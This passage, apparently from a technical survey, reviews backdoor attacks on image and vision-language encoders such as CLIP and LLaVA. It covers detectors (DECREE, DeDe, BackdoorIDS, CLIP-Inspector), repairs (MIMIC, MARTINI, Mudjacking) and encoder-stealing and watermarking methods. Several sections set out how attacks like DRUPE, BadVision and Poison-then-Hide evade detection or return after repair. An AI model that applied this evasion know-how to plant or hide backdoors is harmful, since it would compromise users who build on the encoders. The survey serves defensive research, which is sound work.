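For a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, the largest possible sum is 1,024. Suppose the search ends with a pattern that fully replaces 40 pixels and half replaces another 20. The sum is 50, the relative size is 50 / 1,024 = 0.049, and DECREE flags the encoder. If another encoder needs a pattern with a sum of 180, the relative size is 0.176 and DECREE does not flag it. BadEncoder's own 10 × 10 square has a relative size of 0.098, just below the threshold. DECREE may still flag an encoder with a larger trigger, because the search may find that part of the trigger is enough to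 activate the backdoor. Feng and colleagues report that DECREE remained reliable when they varied the trigger's size, colour and texture.

DECREE was tested on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored. The set included small encoders pretrained on CIFAR10, larger ones pretrained on ImageNet, and versions of CLIP. DECREE detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and falsely flagged two clean ones, for an accuracy of 98.9%. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds on the small encoders, while Neural Cleanse and ABS took minutes, not counting the time to train the classifier they need.

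The search normally used a small part of the pretraining data. When Feng and colleagues replaced this with unrelated STL10 images, the scan still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. A user without the supplier's data can therefore run the scan, as long as the supplier provides the weights.

For backdoors with a target picture, Feng and colleagues tested DECREE only on encoders where the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, which favoured the method. The accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how well DECREE detects weaker backdoors, which may leave the marked embeddings less concentrated. All three backdoors that DECREE missed targeted a set of captions instead of one picture, and Feng and colleagues explain that several captions also make the marked embeddings less concentrated.

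### Attacks that avoid the collapse

An attacker who knows about DECREE can try to evade it by spreading out the embeddings of marked pictures. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attacker's loss that penalises similarity between these embeddings. The altered encoder scored 0.14 and passed DECREE's test, but the attack's success rate dropped from 99.9% to 69.9%.

DRUPE, an attack from 2024, avoids most of this loss in attack success. It moves the embeddings of marked pictures into the range of ordinary embeddings and spreads them over more of the target class's region, where they still fool a classification head. In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) compared several attacks and found that DECREE flagged an encoder with BadEncoder's backdoor but missed one with DRUPE's. When users trained their heads on clean data, DRUPE succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for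 BadEncoder. The penalty in the earlier test probably reduced success more because it pushed marked embeddings apart in all directions, including out of the target class.

This approach does not suit BadVision, the attack on vision-language models, because its marked pictures have to match the target picture in detail. Liu and Zhang instead trained the encoder to respond normally to every pattern except the real trigger. The patterns DECREE found had a relative size of 0.220 for their CLIP encoder and 0.498 for EVA, both close to the clean encoders' values. The same two encoders with BadEncoder's backdoor scored below 0.1, so the scan worked on these large models. BadVision's marked pictures still have very similar features, so DECREE's assumption holds, but its search fails to find a small pattern that produces this similarity.

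Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE may also fail on triggers spread faintly across the whole image. Hou and colleagues report that it could not handle one such attack, CTRL, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies.

### DeDe: rebuilding the picture from its embedding

DeDe checks individual pictures instead of the encoder. Hou and colleagues reason that if a picture of a cat has the embedding of an aeroplane, reconstructing the picture from that embedding will not produce a cat.

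The user first trains a decoder for the suspect encoder. The program hides 90% of each training picture and gives the decoder the small visible part together with the embedding of the whole picture. The decoder learns to rebuild the full picture, and its error is the squared difference between the result and the original:

$$\ell(x)=\big\lVert x-h_d\big(f(x),\,h_e(M\odot x)\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here M is the mask that hides most of the picture, h_e is a small network that processes the visible part, and h_d is the decoder. When checking a new picture, the program hides 99% of it, so the decoder relies almost entirely on the embedding. The program flags the picture if the error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training.

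The decoder needs unlabelled pictures but no information about the encoder's training, the trigger or the user's task. Hou and colleagues trained it either on pictures from the dataset used to plant the backdoor or on unrelated ones from STL10. In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

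| Attack | AUC, same dataset | AUC, STL10 | Marked pictures caught, STL10 | False alarms, STL10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.993 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.911 | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.976 | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Poisoned captions, CLIP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP | 0.925 | 0.798 | 72.1% | 27.9% |

DeDe separates DRUPE's marked pictures from clean ones about as well as it does BadEncoder's, which suggests that spreading out the embeddings does not help an attack evade DeDe. This makes sense because DeDe compares each picture with its own embedding and does not rely on marked pictures resembling one another.

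The last two columns are less informative than the AUC. Half the pictures in the test set had the trigger, and in every row except CTRL's the two rates add up to 100%, as they would if exactly half the pictures were flagged. A user does not know what share of incoming pictures has a trigger and would have to rely on a fixed rule such as the factor of 1.5. That rule uses the average error from training, when the decoder is given ten times as much of each picture as it is in use, so even clean pictures may exceed the threshold.

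For CTRL, Hou and colleagues also changed the method, hiding only 75% of each picture in training and adding embeddings of random noise. A defender who did not know which attack to expect would have no reason to make these changes.

### BackdoorIDS: hiding a picture piece by piece

BackdoorIDS, a detector that Huang and colleagues proposed in March 2026, requires no training and no pictures other than the one being tested. It covers that picture bit by bit and records how the embedding changes. A clean picture's embedding drifts gradually as more of the picture is covered. If the picture contains a trigger, its embedding hardly moves at first, because the trigger almost entirely determines it. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the backdoor stops working and the embedding jumps.

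BackdoorIDS divides the picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and hides them one at a time in random order. It uses only the embeddings from the first three quarters of the sequence, about 190 in total, because even clean embeddings shift abruptly when almost nothing is left to see. To set a radius, it averages the cosine distances between the first five embeddings and multiplies the result by 5 for small encoders or 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm then groups embeddings that lie within this radius of one another. BackdoorIDS flags the picture if the embeddings form more than one group.

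Suppose the first five embeddings of a clean picture are 0.02 apart on average. Multiplying by 5 gives a radius of 0.1, and if each later embedding is within that distance of the one before it, all the embeddings form one group. In a picture with the trigger, the first five might be only 0.001 apart, which gives a radius of 0.005. A jump of 0.3 when the trigger fails then splits the embeddings into two groups.

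Huang and colleagues compared BackdoorIDS with DeDe on test sets in which 5% of pictures had triggers. They trained DeDe's decoder on STL10.

| Attack and encoder | BackdoorIDS, caught | BackdoorIDS, false alarms | DeDe, caught | DeDe, false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.78% | 17.38% | 89.01% | 18.50% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.75% | 19.18% | 69.94% | 20.94% |
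| BadCLIP, CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.08% | 28.38% | 70.20% | 25.26% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.84% | 25.76% | 55.12% | 27.97% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00% | 23.78% | 7.00% | 29.68% |

BackdoorIDS caught more marked pictures than DeDe in every case. DeDe did much worse than in its designers' tests, and with BadVision it flagged clean pictures four times as often as marked ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to errors in reconstructing complex photographs. The training data for DeDe's decoder may also have contributed, since STL10's small pictures of single animals and vehicles are very different from the everyday scenes in this test.

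About half of the DRUPE pictures that BackdoorIDS missed did not activate the backdoor anyway, so the 82.75% slightly understates its usefulness.

False alarms are the main obstacle to using BackdoorIDS. In the BadEncoder test, a set of 10,000 pictures would contain 500 with triggers, of which BackdoorIDS would catch about 479. It would also flag about 1,651 of the 9,500 clean pictures, so only 22% of its alarms would be correct. If only one picture in a thousand had a trigger, that share would fall to about half a percent. A system that rejected every flagged picture would also be considerably less useful. With rejections counted as errors, accuracy on clean pictures of house numbers fell from 79.11% to 65.69%.

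Users can reduce the false alarms by changing the settings. Huang and colleagues report that basing the radius on more than five embeddings brought the false-alarm rate close to zero, while the detection rate stayed well above that of earlier methods. Initial increases in the scaling factor also reduced false alarms with little loss of detection. These results suggest that the default settings in the table are far from ideal for a system that seldom receives a trigger.

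Detection failed completely on CLIP ViT-B/32 when Huang and colleagues compressed the images as JPEGs at a quality setting below 40. The extra computation is tolerable in most settings. A check took 0.03 seconds on the small encoders and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA, which already needs almost ten seconds to answer.

### CLIP-Inspector

Developers often adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only the text prompts that describe the classes. In one version, a small extra network adjusts these prompts for each picture. Whoever does the tuning can hide a backdoor in that network, so that a trigger barely affects the picture's embedding but changes the prompts that the embedding is compared with. A scan of the image encoder would then miss the backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner designed for this case, which also works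 when the backdoor is in the encoder.

Like Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector searches for a trigger for each class in turn. The difference is that it looks for a faint pattern over the whole picture instead of a small patch. It limits the change to 4 of 255 brightness levels per pixel and looks for the pattern δ that maximises the average of

$$l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}l_{c'}(x+\delta)$$

where l_c is the similarity between the picture and the prompt for class c. This is the margin by which the class wins, and the search needs only 1,000 unlabelled pictures that show none of the classes. The program then tests the pattern on other pictures and computes

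$$S(c)=z_{\text{success}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

Each z measures how far the class is from the average of all classes, in standard deviations. A target class should have a high success rate and a low loss, and therefore a high S. The program standardises the values of S in the same way and flags the model if the highest reaches 2.

Jindal and colleagues built 50 models, one clean and four with different backdoors for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly. It missed two backdoors, one in a model for textures and one in a model for satellite pictures, and flagged a clean classifier of aircraft types. Its accuracy was therefore 94%, but a scanner that flagged every model would have scored 80%, because 40 of the 50 had backdoors. Its AUC, which does not depend on this imbalance, was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing, and 0.687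 for a later method called Pixel Backdoor. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because only ten of the models were clean.

The user must supply the weights and a list of possible target classes. For datasets with many classes, Jindal and colleagues searched only 50 candidate classes and made sure the real target was among them. The search took less than an hour on one A100 graphics processor, so at the same speed a full scan of ImageNet's 1,000 classes could take up to 20 hours.

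The decision rule also cannot work for tasks with very few classes. The highest of n standardised scores is at most √(n−1), so with four classes no score can exceed 1.73, which is short of 2. With two classes, the scores are always 1 and −1 unless they are tied, so no threshold could separate a clean tumour detector from a backdoored one. A user could look at the success rates of the reconstructed triggers instead, but Jindal and colleagues do not test this.

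A smaller test used models whose image encoders had been backdoored by fine-tuning all of CLIP with three kinds of blended trigger, without an extra prompt network. CLIP-Inspector distinguished the clean models from the backdoored ones without any changes. Its search needs only a score for each class, which a zero-shot system provides even though it contains no classifier. Feng and colleagues had argued that the lack of a classifier prevents class-based scanners from examining such a system. The user still has to include the attacker's target in the list of classes.

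An attacker can try to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. Jindal and colleagues simulated this by also training the model to label pictures correctly when the trigger was slightly distorted. The reconstructed triggers became about 20% less effective, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably. The attack's success rate fell more, by 30 to 40% on average.

### Using the reconstructed trigger for repair

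The pattern that CLIP-Inspector finds can also help remove the backdoor. The user adds the pattern for the most suspicious class to some clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them, which teaches it to ignore the pattern. Unlike detection, this repair requires labelled pictures from the user's task.

Jindal and colleagues report averages over the ten datasets for five attacks, including the one designed to avoid detection. The repair reduced the real trigger's success rate from 84.37% to 6.10%. The rate fell below 8% for every attack, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The reconstructed patterns therefore seem to affect the model much as the attacker's triggers do, even where they look different. But if the scan identifies the wrong class, the user will train the model to ignore the wrong pattern. This could have happened on the satellite pictures,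 where the scan failed to identify two of the four target classes.

### Tests on Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues ran the most recent comparison, using their own attack, whose backdoor stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the encoder. They scanned five backdoored ResNet-50 models before fine-tuning on aerial scenes, five after, and ten clean ones for comparison.

DECREE flagged none of the backdoored encoders that Jin and colleagues tested, before or after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor was suppressed, so there may have been little to detect. After fine-tuning, the trigger worked 87% of the time, but it was a faint pattern over the whole image, a type DECREE had detected poorly from the start. Jin and colleagues also wrote their own version of DECREE, and their detection table includes no older attack, such as BadEncoder, to confirm that this version works. The failure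 is consistent with other evidence on faint triggers, but such a check would have made the result stronger.

Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five fine-tuned models. This was probably luck, because the real target class was not among the five it listed as most suspicious.

Filtering out the pictures that DeDe flagged reduced the attack's success rate from 87.05% to 17.68% on ResNet-50 and from 53.42% to 6.97% on CLIP, but it also removed 79% of clean pictures on ResNet-50 and 89% on CLIP. Among the marked pictures that passed the filter on ResNet-50, the attack still succeeded 95.56% of the time. The filtered success rate seems to count rejected pictures as failed attacks. If so, about 18.5% of marked pictures passed on ResNet-50 (17.68 / 95.56), compared with 21.2% of clean ones, and on CLIP the shares were 10.6% and 11.1%. DeDe was therefore rejecting pictures almost regardless of whether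 they had a trigger, which fits the near-random AUC that Jin and colleagues report.

CLIP-Inspector did much better. Jin and colleagues adapted it to models that a user had fully fine-tuned, and it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models they tried. After the repair step, accuracy was almost unchanged at 95.07%, and the real trigger's success rate was 2.15%. In a test with 45 equally common classes, about 2.2% of pictures show the target class anyway, so the trigger had essentially stopped working.

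This is the strongest result any detector has achieved against a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning, but it does not prove that CLIP-Inspector is better than DECREE at examining encoders. The two detectors scanned different networks, and Jin and colleagues report no scans of clean CLIP models, so the false-alarm rate in this setting is unknown. The accuracy figures also suggest that they scanned the models after fine-tuning, when the backdoor was active and the aerial classes were known. A user checking an encoder on the day of download would have neither an active backdoor to detect nor a known set of classes.

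### Detection when only embeddings are available

Customers of a paid encoder service cannot run most of these methods, because they never receive the weights.

| Method | What it examines | What the user needs | Usable with embeddings alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | Finished classifier | Weights, classes, clean pictures | No |
| MNTD, encoder version | Encoder | Hundreds of shadow encoders | Yes, but close to guessing on BadEncoder |
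| DECREE | Encoder | Weights, unlabelled pictures | No |
| CLIP-Inspector | Finished CLIP classifier | Weights, classes, 1,000 unlabelled pictures | No |
| DeDe | Each incoming picture | Unlabelled pictures to train a decoder | Yes |
| BackdoorIDS | Each incoming picture | Nothing else | Yes |

Neural Cleanse, DECREE and CLIP-Inspector all calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, which requires the weights. Fu and colleagues estimated this from embeddings alone, but they needed about a million queries per encoder. None of the detection tests described here used this approach.

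DeDe and BackdoorIDS are the practical options, but they require very different numbers of queries. DeDe needs an embedding of every picture used to train its decoder. Each check then uses one embedding, which the system has to request anyway. BackdoorIDS needs no embeddings in advance but uses about 190 per picture checked, so a customer who checked everything would pay for roughly 190 times as many queries. Checking only suspicious or important pictures would be cheaper.

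Neither DeDe nor BackdoorIDS can detect a backdoor in the service's encoder until a marked picture arrives, and even then most alarms may be false. There is also little evidence that either method works against the newest attacks. DeDe failed against Poison-then-Hide, and Jin and colleagues did not include BackdoorIDS among the seven defences they tested.

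## Tests of methods that remove or block the backdoor

A user who suspects that an encoder has a backdoor may still want to keep the encoder, because a replacement could be less accurate or take too much computing power to train. Most repairs change the encoder's weights so that the trigger stops working. Another approach leaves the backdoor in place and limits how much any small part of an image can influence the predicted label.

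### Pruning idle neurons

Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, assumes that a backdoor relies on neurons that are inactive on clean pictures. The user runs clean pictures through the network and records the average activation of each channel, a group of neurons that responds to one feature anywhere in the picture. The user then switches off the least active channels and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. The pictures used to choose the channels don't need labels.

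In *Mudjacking*, Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024) adapted the method to an encoder with BadEncoder's backdoor. They pruned half of the channels that were idle on one clean picture, then trained the encoder for 50 more epochs on its pretraining data. The attack's success rate fell from 99.82% to 6.65%, and accuracy from 76.46% to 71.92%. Pruning may have contributed little to the drop in attack success, since Sha and colleagues had nearly erased the same backdoor with one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning.

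Pruning did much worse against TransTroj. When Wang and colleagues switched off half the channels in a ResNet-18, the attack still succeeded 89.59% of the time, while accuracy on the pet set dropped from 88.33% to 76.73%. One would expect this because the attack's trigger is designed to imitate the target class, here the Samoyed, so the backdoor probably uses channels that real photographs of Samoyeds also activate. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, similarly criticise pruning defences for often failing to identify the parameters responsible for a backdoor.

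### Re-initialising the last layers

A user who plans to fine-tune the encoder can first overwrite its last few layers with random values. This needs no data beyond the user's own labelled pictures, but the overwritten layers have to be trained from scratch on those pictures.

Wang and colleagues tried this on the same pet classifier and averaged the results over 100 trials. TransTroj's success rate stayed high until they replaced the last four of the network's 17 convolutional layers, when it fell from 99.73% to 32.92%. Accuracy fell from 88.33% to 79.49%, so the classifier made about three quarters more errors. The attack was still far from harmless, since guessing among the 37 breeds would pick the target less than 3% of the time. The small pet dataset also makes this repair harder. A user with more data might lose less accuracy, but the experiment did not test that.

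### MIMIC: copying the encoder into a new one

MIMIC, introduced in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024), discards the suspect encoder's weights. It trains a second encoder, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to imitate the suspect one on clean pictures. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" network learns from a "teacher". Since the clean pictures contain no trigger, the hope is that the student will learn only the useful behaviour.

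Let f be the suspect encoder and f′ the student. For each picture x, training lowers

$$\big(1-s(f(x),f'(x))\big)+\lambda_1 L_{\text{contrast}}+\lambda_2\sum_{l}\beta_l\,\big\lVert A_l(x)-A'_l(x)\big\rVert_2$$

The first term makes the student's embeddings similar to the teacher's. The second is SimCLR's loss, which trains the student directly on the pictures. In the third, A_l(x) is the teacher's attention map, which shows how strongly layer l responds at each position in the picture, and A′_l(x) is the student's. The weight β_l sets how closely the student must match the teacher at that layer.

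Mutual information, which Hibernated Backdoor applied to gradients, determines these weights. Its exact definition, for two random quantities X and Z, is

$$I(X;Z)=H(X)-H(X\mid Z)$$

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Z) is what remains of it once Z is known. Han and colleagues estimate it between each layer's output and the final embedding, and give layers with higher values more weight. They prove that it cannot decrease from one layer to the next, and conclude that most of the useful knowledge is in the last layers. The proof applies to any network in which each layer depends only on the one before, whatever the input, so it does not by itself separate useful behaviour from a backdoor. Their measurements do show a difference. On clean pictures the mutual information rises with depth, while on pictures with the trigger it stays close to zero. A likely reason is that the trigger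 gives all pictures nearly the same embedding, which leaves almost no variation for earlier layers to predict.

Every method used the same 2,000 clean pictures, or 4% of the pretraining data. The table gives averages over six combinations of small encoders and tasks, all with BadEncoder's backdoor.

| Repair | Accuracy | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.30% | 97.67% |
| Fine-tuning the encoder | 68.17% | 17.54% |
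| Fine-pruning | 69.64% | 20.99% |
| Training against the pattern DECREE finds | 68.71% | 78.10% |
| MIMIC | 76.77% | 8.14% |

The DECREE result shows that a pattern can be good enough to expose a backdoor but not to remove it. MIMIC's lead over fine-tuning and pruning is smaller than it looks, because the baseline rate in Jia and colleagues' tests of the same six combinations averaged about 18%. MIMIC's clearest advantage is that it preserves average accuracy, although that average combines a gain of about 7 points on house numbers with an average loss of 2.8 points on the other tasks.

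One of the paper's controls is doubtful. Han and colleagues applied MIMIC to a clean encoder to check that it does little harm, and report accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% on three tasks. These figures match those for the repaired backdoored encoder to two decimal places, so they are probably not separate measurements.

A student trained from random starting weights can still learn the teacher's backdoor. When Han and colleagues trained a student to match the teacher's embeddings but not its attention maps, the trigger still worked 69.04% of the time, although no training picture contained it. They attribute this to copying the complete embedding. The full method remained effective when they put triggers in a quarter of the supposedly clean pictures, and when an attacker tried to make the mutual information look normal. That attack succeeded only 33.29% of the time before the repair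 and 11.88% after it.

All of these encoders were small ResNet18 networks. Four per cent of CLIP's training set would be 16 million pictures, and these tests don't show that a few thousand would be enough to train a large encoder from scratch.

### MARTINI: rebuilding the trigger

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents MARTINI. Like CLIP-Inspector's repair, MARTINI retrains the model on correctly labelled pictures that contain a reconstructed trigger. Many methods search for a fixed patch, so they do not help when the trigger is a colour filter or a pattern that varies with the picture. MARTINI tries to reproduce these triggers as well. It converts a clean picture into internal features, alters them region by region with small adjustable filters, and decodes the result into a new picture. It adjusts the filters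 until the new pictures affect the suspect model in the same way as the attacker's would.

Across 14 attacks on image classifiers, MARTINI lowered the average success rate from 96.56% to 5.17%, while the best of 12 competing methods lowered it to 26.56%. An attacker who simulated MARTINI while planting the backdoor gained little. This attack succeeded 66.20% of the time before the repair and 10.33% after it. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 92% to 83%, which a user might notice.

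These results are for classifiers. The paper reports that MARTINI also works in self-supervised learning, but the method needs correct labels for the pictures it creates. A user with a particular task has these labels, but someone cleaning an encoder for general use may not.

### Mudjacking: repair after a report

Mudjacking begins after a customer notices that a classifier has mislabelled a picture x_b. The customer sends x_b to the encoder's provider, along with a reference picture x_r of the same class that the classifier labelled correctly. The provider has the encoder's weights but does not know the customer's classifier or what the trigger looks like.

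To find the trigger, the provider covers one part of x_b at a time and scores that part by how much the dissimilarity between the two embeddings, 1 − s(h(x_b), h(x_r)), falls. Here h is the encoder before the repair. For example, if the dissimilarity starts at 0.9 and covering a piece of sky lowers it to 0.88, that piece scores 0.02. If covering a white square in the corner lowers it to 0.2, the square scores 0.7. A clustering algorithm divides the pixels into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and the provider treats the high-scoring group as the trigger t.

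The provider then trains a repaired encoder h′ to minimise the sum of three losses:

$$L_e=-s\big(h'(x_b),h'(x_r)\big)$$

$$L_l=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}s\big(h(x),h'(x)\big)$$

$$L_g=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}s\big(h'(x\oplus t),h'(x)\big)$$

V contains the reference picture and a set of clean, unlabelled pictures. The loss term L_e corrects the embedding of the reported picture, and L_l keeps ordinary embeddings unchanged, as L2 does in BadEncoder. L_g reverses the effect of BadEncoder's L0 by training the encoder to give a picture the same embedding with and without the trigger.

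Liu and colleagues normally used 50,000 clean pictures, but results on STL10 levelled off at about 5,000. The pictures did not have to come from the pretraining set. The table shows their results for BadEncoder. Their success rate excludes pictures of the target class, so a trigger that has no effect should score only a few per cent.

| Encoder and head | Success, before and after | Accuracy on unmarked pictures, before and after | Accuracy on marked pictures, before and after |
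| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10, STL10 | 99.82%, 2.39% | 76.46%, 76.59% | 0.10%, 73.38% |
| CIFAR10, SVHN | 98.92%, 5.97% | 69.07%, 78.49% | 0.53%, 65.39% |
| STL10, CIFAR10 | 97.07%, 2.59% | 86.64%, 86.39% | 1.24%, 81.20% |
| CLIP, STL10 | 99.92%, 0.42% | 96.70%, 95.65% | 0.04%, 95.06% |

The last column matters because a repair can lower the success rate without making the labels correct. When Liu and colleagues retrained only the head, with the reported picture added to its training data, the success rate fell to 0.44%, but the head labelled only 11.14% of marked pictures correctly. The trigger no longer produced "truck", but it still overrode what the picture showed. Even a head trained on clean pictures with the exact trigger added labelled only 58.91% correctly, because the encoder had removed much of the information the head needed.

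Mudjacking works poorly when it cannot locate the trigger. Against a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.14% to 59.82%. When the researchers supplied the exact pattern, the rate fell to 7.35%, so the weakness is in finding the trigger, not in the training that follows. Each trigger also needs its own report, so repairing an encoder with five backdoors could require five separate incidents. In a test with two coloured squares placed at random positions, the success rate was 38.42% after the first repair and 2.32% after the second.

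A customer who receives only embeddings cannot carry out this repair and must rely on the provider. Relying on the provider is reasonable if it is honest and unknowingly adopted someone else's altered encoder, but useless if it planted the backdoor itself. Customers may also have to retrain their heads after the repair. Liu and colleagues assume that reports are honest and leave open whether a malicious customer could damage the encoder with a false report.

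### Backdoors that return after repair

The MIMIC and Mudjacking results come from encoders that stayed frozen after the repair. Jin and colleagues tested what happens when the user fine-tunes the repaired encoder on clean data. They applied several repairs to ResNet-50 encoders with the Poison-then-Hide backdoor, which stays dormant until fine-tuning activates it. The task was again classifying aerial scenes, where a harmless trigger would score about 2%.

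| Repair | Backdoor at the time | Success before repair | Right after repair | After clean fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Dormant | 0.01% | | 87.05% |
| Fine-pruning | Dormant | 0.01% | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| MIMIC variant, clean teacher | Dormant | 0.01% | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC variant, pruned teacher | Dormant | 0.01% | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| Fine-pruning | Active | 87.05% | 20.13% | 47.63% |
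| MIMIC variant, clean teacher | Active | 87.05% | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC variant, pruned teacher | Active | 87.05% | 2.89% | 25.06% |
| MARTINI | Active | 99.51% | 99.85% | 81.50% |

Pruning an active backdoor looked fairly successful at first, although it cut accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%. Further fine-tuning restored the accuracy but also much of the backdoor. For the dormant backdoors, low attack success rates right after repair don't show that the repair worked, because the rate was already 0.01% beforehand. Compared with the 87.05% that an unrepaired encoder reaches after fine-tuning, every repair helped, but none was reliable. Results also varied considerably between runs. The 47.49% result, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about ±25 points.

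The MIMIC rows are limited evidence about the published method because Jin and colleagues tested a different setup. Han and colleagues use the suspect encoder as the teacher and start the student from random weights. Jin and colleagues use a clean or pruned encoder as the teacher and the suspect encoder as the student, so their student may keep traces of the backdoor that a new network would not have. A user who had a trustworthy clean encoder could also use it directly. The original MIMIC has not been tested against later fine-tuning.

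In the MARTINI row, Jin and colleagues describe the model as fine-tuned, but its starting accuracy and attack success rate are exactly those they report for the encoder before the attacker hides the backdoor. No victim would receive that version. MARTINI still clearly failed on it. Accuracy dropped from 92.21% to 61.97% with no reduction in the attack's success rate, which fell to 81.50% only after clean fine-tuning.

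The attack's own hiding stage is the best reason to distrust a test made immediately after a repair. In that stage, the attacker suppresses the backdoor much as a defender would, but knows the exact trigger. Clean fine-tuning still brings the backdoor back, so a repair can evidently suppress the response to a trigger without removing what produces it.

A repaired encoder needs another test after each new round of training and after compression. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until someone prunes the model or quantises it, which means storing its weights at lower precision.

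Checking whether a backdoor still works is harder for users than for researchers, who know the trigger because they planted it. A user who has found an image containing the trigger can keep it and check its label after every change. A user without such an image can only run a detector again. The strongest candidate, CLIP-Inspector, needs a CLIP model and a list of classes.

### PatchGuard's empty guarantee

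Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a test against known attacks. PatchGuard aims to prove that no patch up to a certain size, whatever its colours or position, can change a picture's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack that uses such a patch.

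PatchGuard uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small area of the picture, so a small patch can corrupt only some of the features. It then combines them in a way that limits the influence of any small group. Simple voting illustrates the principle. If 100 features each vote for a class and a patch controls 10 of them, the patch can move 10 votes from the leading class to the runner-up. The label is safe only if the leading class is more than 20 votes ahead.

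Jia and colleagues applied PatchGuard to classifiers built on encoders with BadEncoder's backdoor. The attack's success rate fell from over 98% to 56.34% on traffic signs, 59.89% on house numbers and 46.46% on STL10. However, certified accuracy, the minimum accuracy PatchGuard guarantees under attack, was 0% on all three.

They suspect that the bound is too pessimistic for this attack, because the proof must allow for a different worst-case patch on every picture, while BadEncoder always uses the same square. Picture size probably matters too. Suppose each feature covers 17 × 17 pixels. In a 32 × 32 picture, a 10 × 10 patch in the centre overlaps the area of every feature, so the proof cannot rely on any of them. In a 224 × 224 picture, a 50 × 50 patch overlaps the areas of at most about 10% of the features, which leaves many more to outweigh it. Jia and colleagues tested only the small pictures.

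The guarantee would not extend to every trigger even with larger pictures, because the faint patterns used by TransTroj and Poison-then-Hide cover the whole picture and could affect every feature.

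## Experiments with backdoors as ownership marks

The owner of an encoder can plant a backdoor in it, which researchers call a backdoor watermark, to help prove theft later. The owner trains the encoder to respond unusually to a secret pattern, then sends pictures with that pattern to any service suspected of using a copy. An unusual response is evidence that the service contains the stolen encoder.

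A thief might take the encoder's files, for example with a dishonest employee's help. A customer of a paid encoder service can also train a new network to imitate the embeddings it returns. Either thief can then add a classification head to the copy and sell only labels. The owner has to plant the mark without knowing what those labels will be, much as a malicious supplier has to guess what users will build.

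### Copying an encoder by querying it

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *StolenEncoder* that a thief can copy an encoder cheaply by sending each of a modest number of unlabelled pictures to the service once and training a new encoder to produce the same embeddings. The thief also trains the new encoder to give flipped, recoloured and grey versions of a picture the embedding that the service returned for the original. Because a contrastively trained encoder gives such versions similar embeddings, the thief gets extra training data without paying for more queries.

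Copying CLIP took 113,000 pictures, less than 0.03% of its training data, and 53.9 hours on one graphics card. Classifiers that used the copy for four tasks had at least 93% of the accuracy they had with the original. Copying a commercial encoder from the company Clarifai cost $16, while training and testing four classifiers through the company's service cost $931.60.

*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) estimates that one pretraining run of a ResNet-50 encoder costs $5,713.92 and that copying the encoder into a larger network costs $72.49, including $50 for 50,000 queries.

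*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) presents Cont-Steal, an attack that makes fuller use of the embeddings. It trains the copy much as SimCLR trains an encoder, by making the copy's embedding of a picture resemble the original encoder's embedding of that picture and differ from the embeddings of other pictures. In one test, the thief copied an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10 by sending it STL10 pictures. A classifier built on the copy was 71.4% accurate on STL10, compared with 45.7% when the thief matched each embedding separately.

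### Marks that show in a service's labels

The watermark that Wu and colleagues designed makes a service mislabel marked pictures. Starting from the clean encoder f, the owner trains a marked encoder f′ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f(x),f'(x\oplus e)\big)-\frac{\eta}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f(x),f'(x)\big)$$

where η is 0.5. The first term pushes the embedding of a picture with trigger e away from its normal value, and the second, like BadEncoder's L2, keeps ordinary embeddings in place. To test a service, the owner collects pictures suited to its task, sends each one with and without the trigger, and counts how often the label changes. In six tests on marked encoders, between 80% and 94% of labels changed.

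Lv, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SSL-WM*, instead train the encoder to give all marked pictures nearly the same embedding. Alongside the usual pretraining loss, the owner minimises

$$-\sum_{i\neq j}s\big(f'(x_i\oplus e),\,f'(x_j\oplus e)\big)$$

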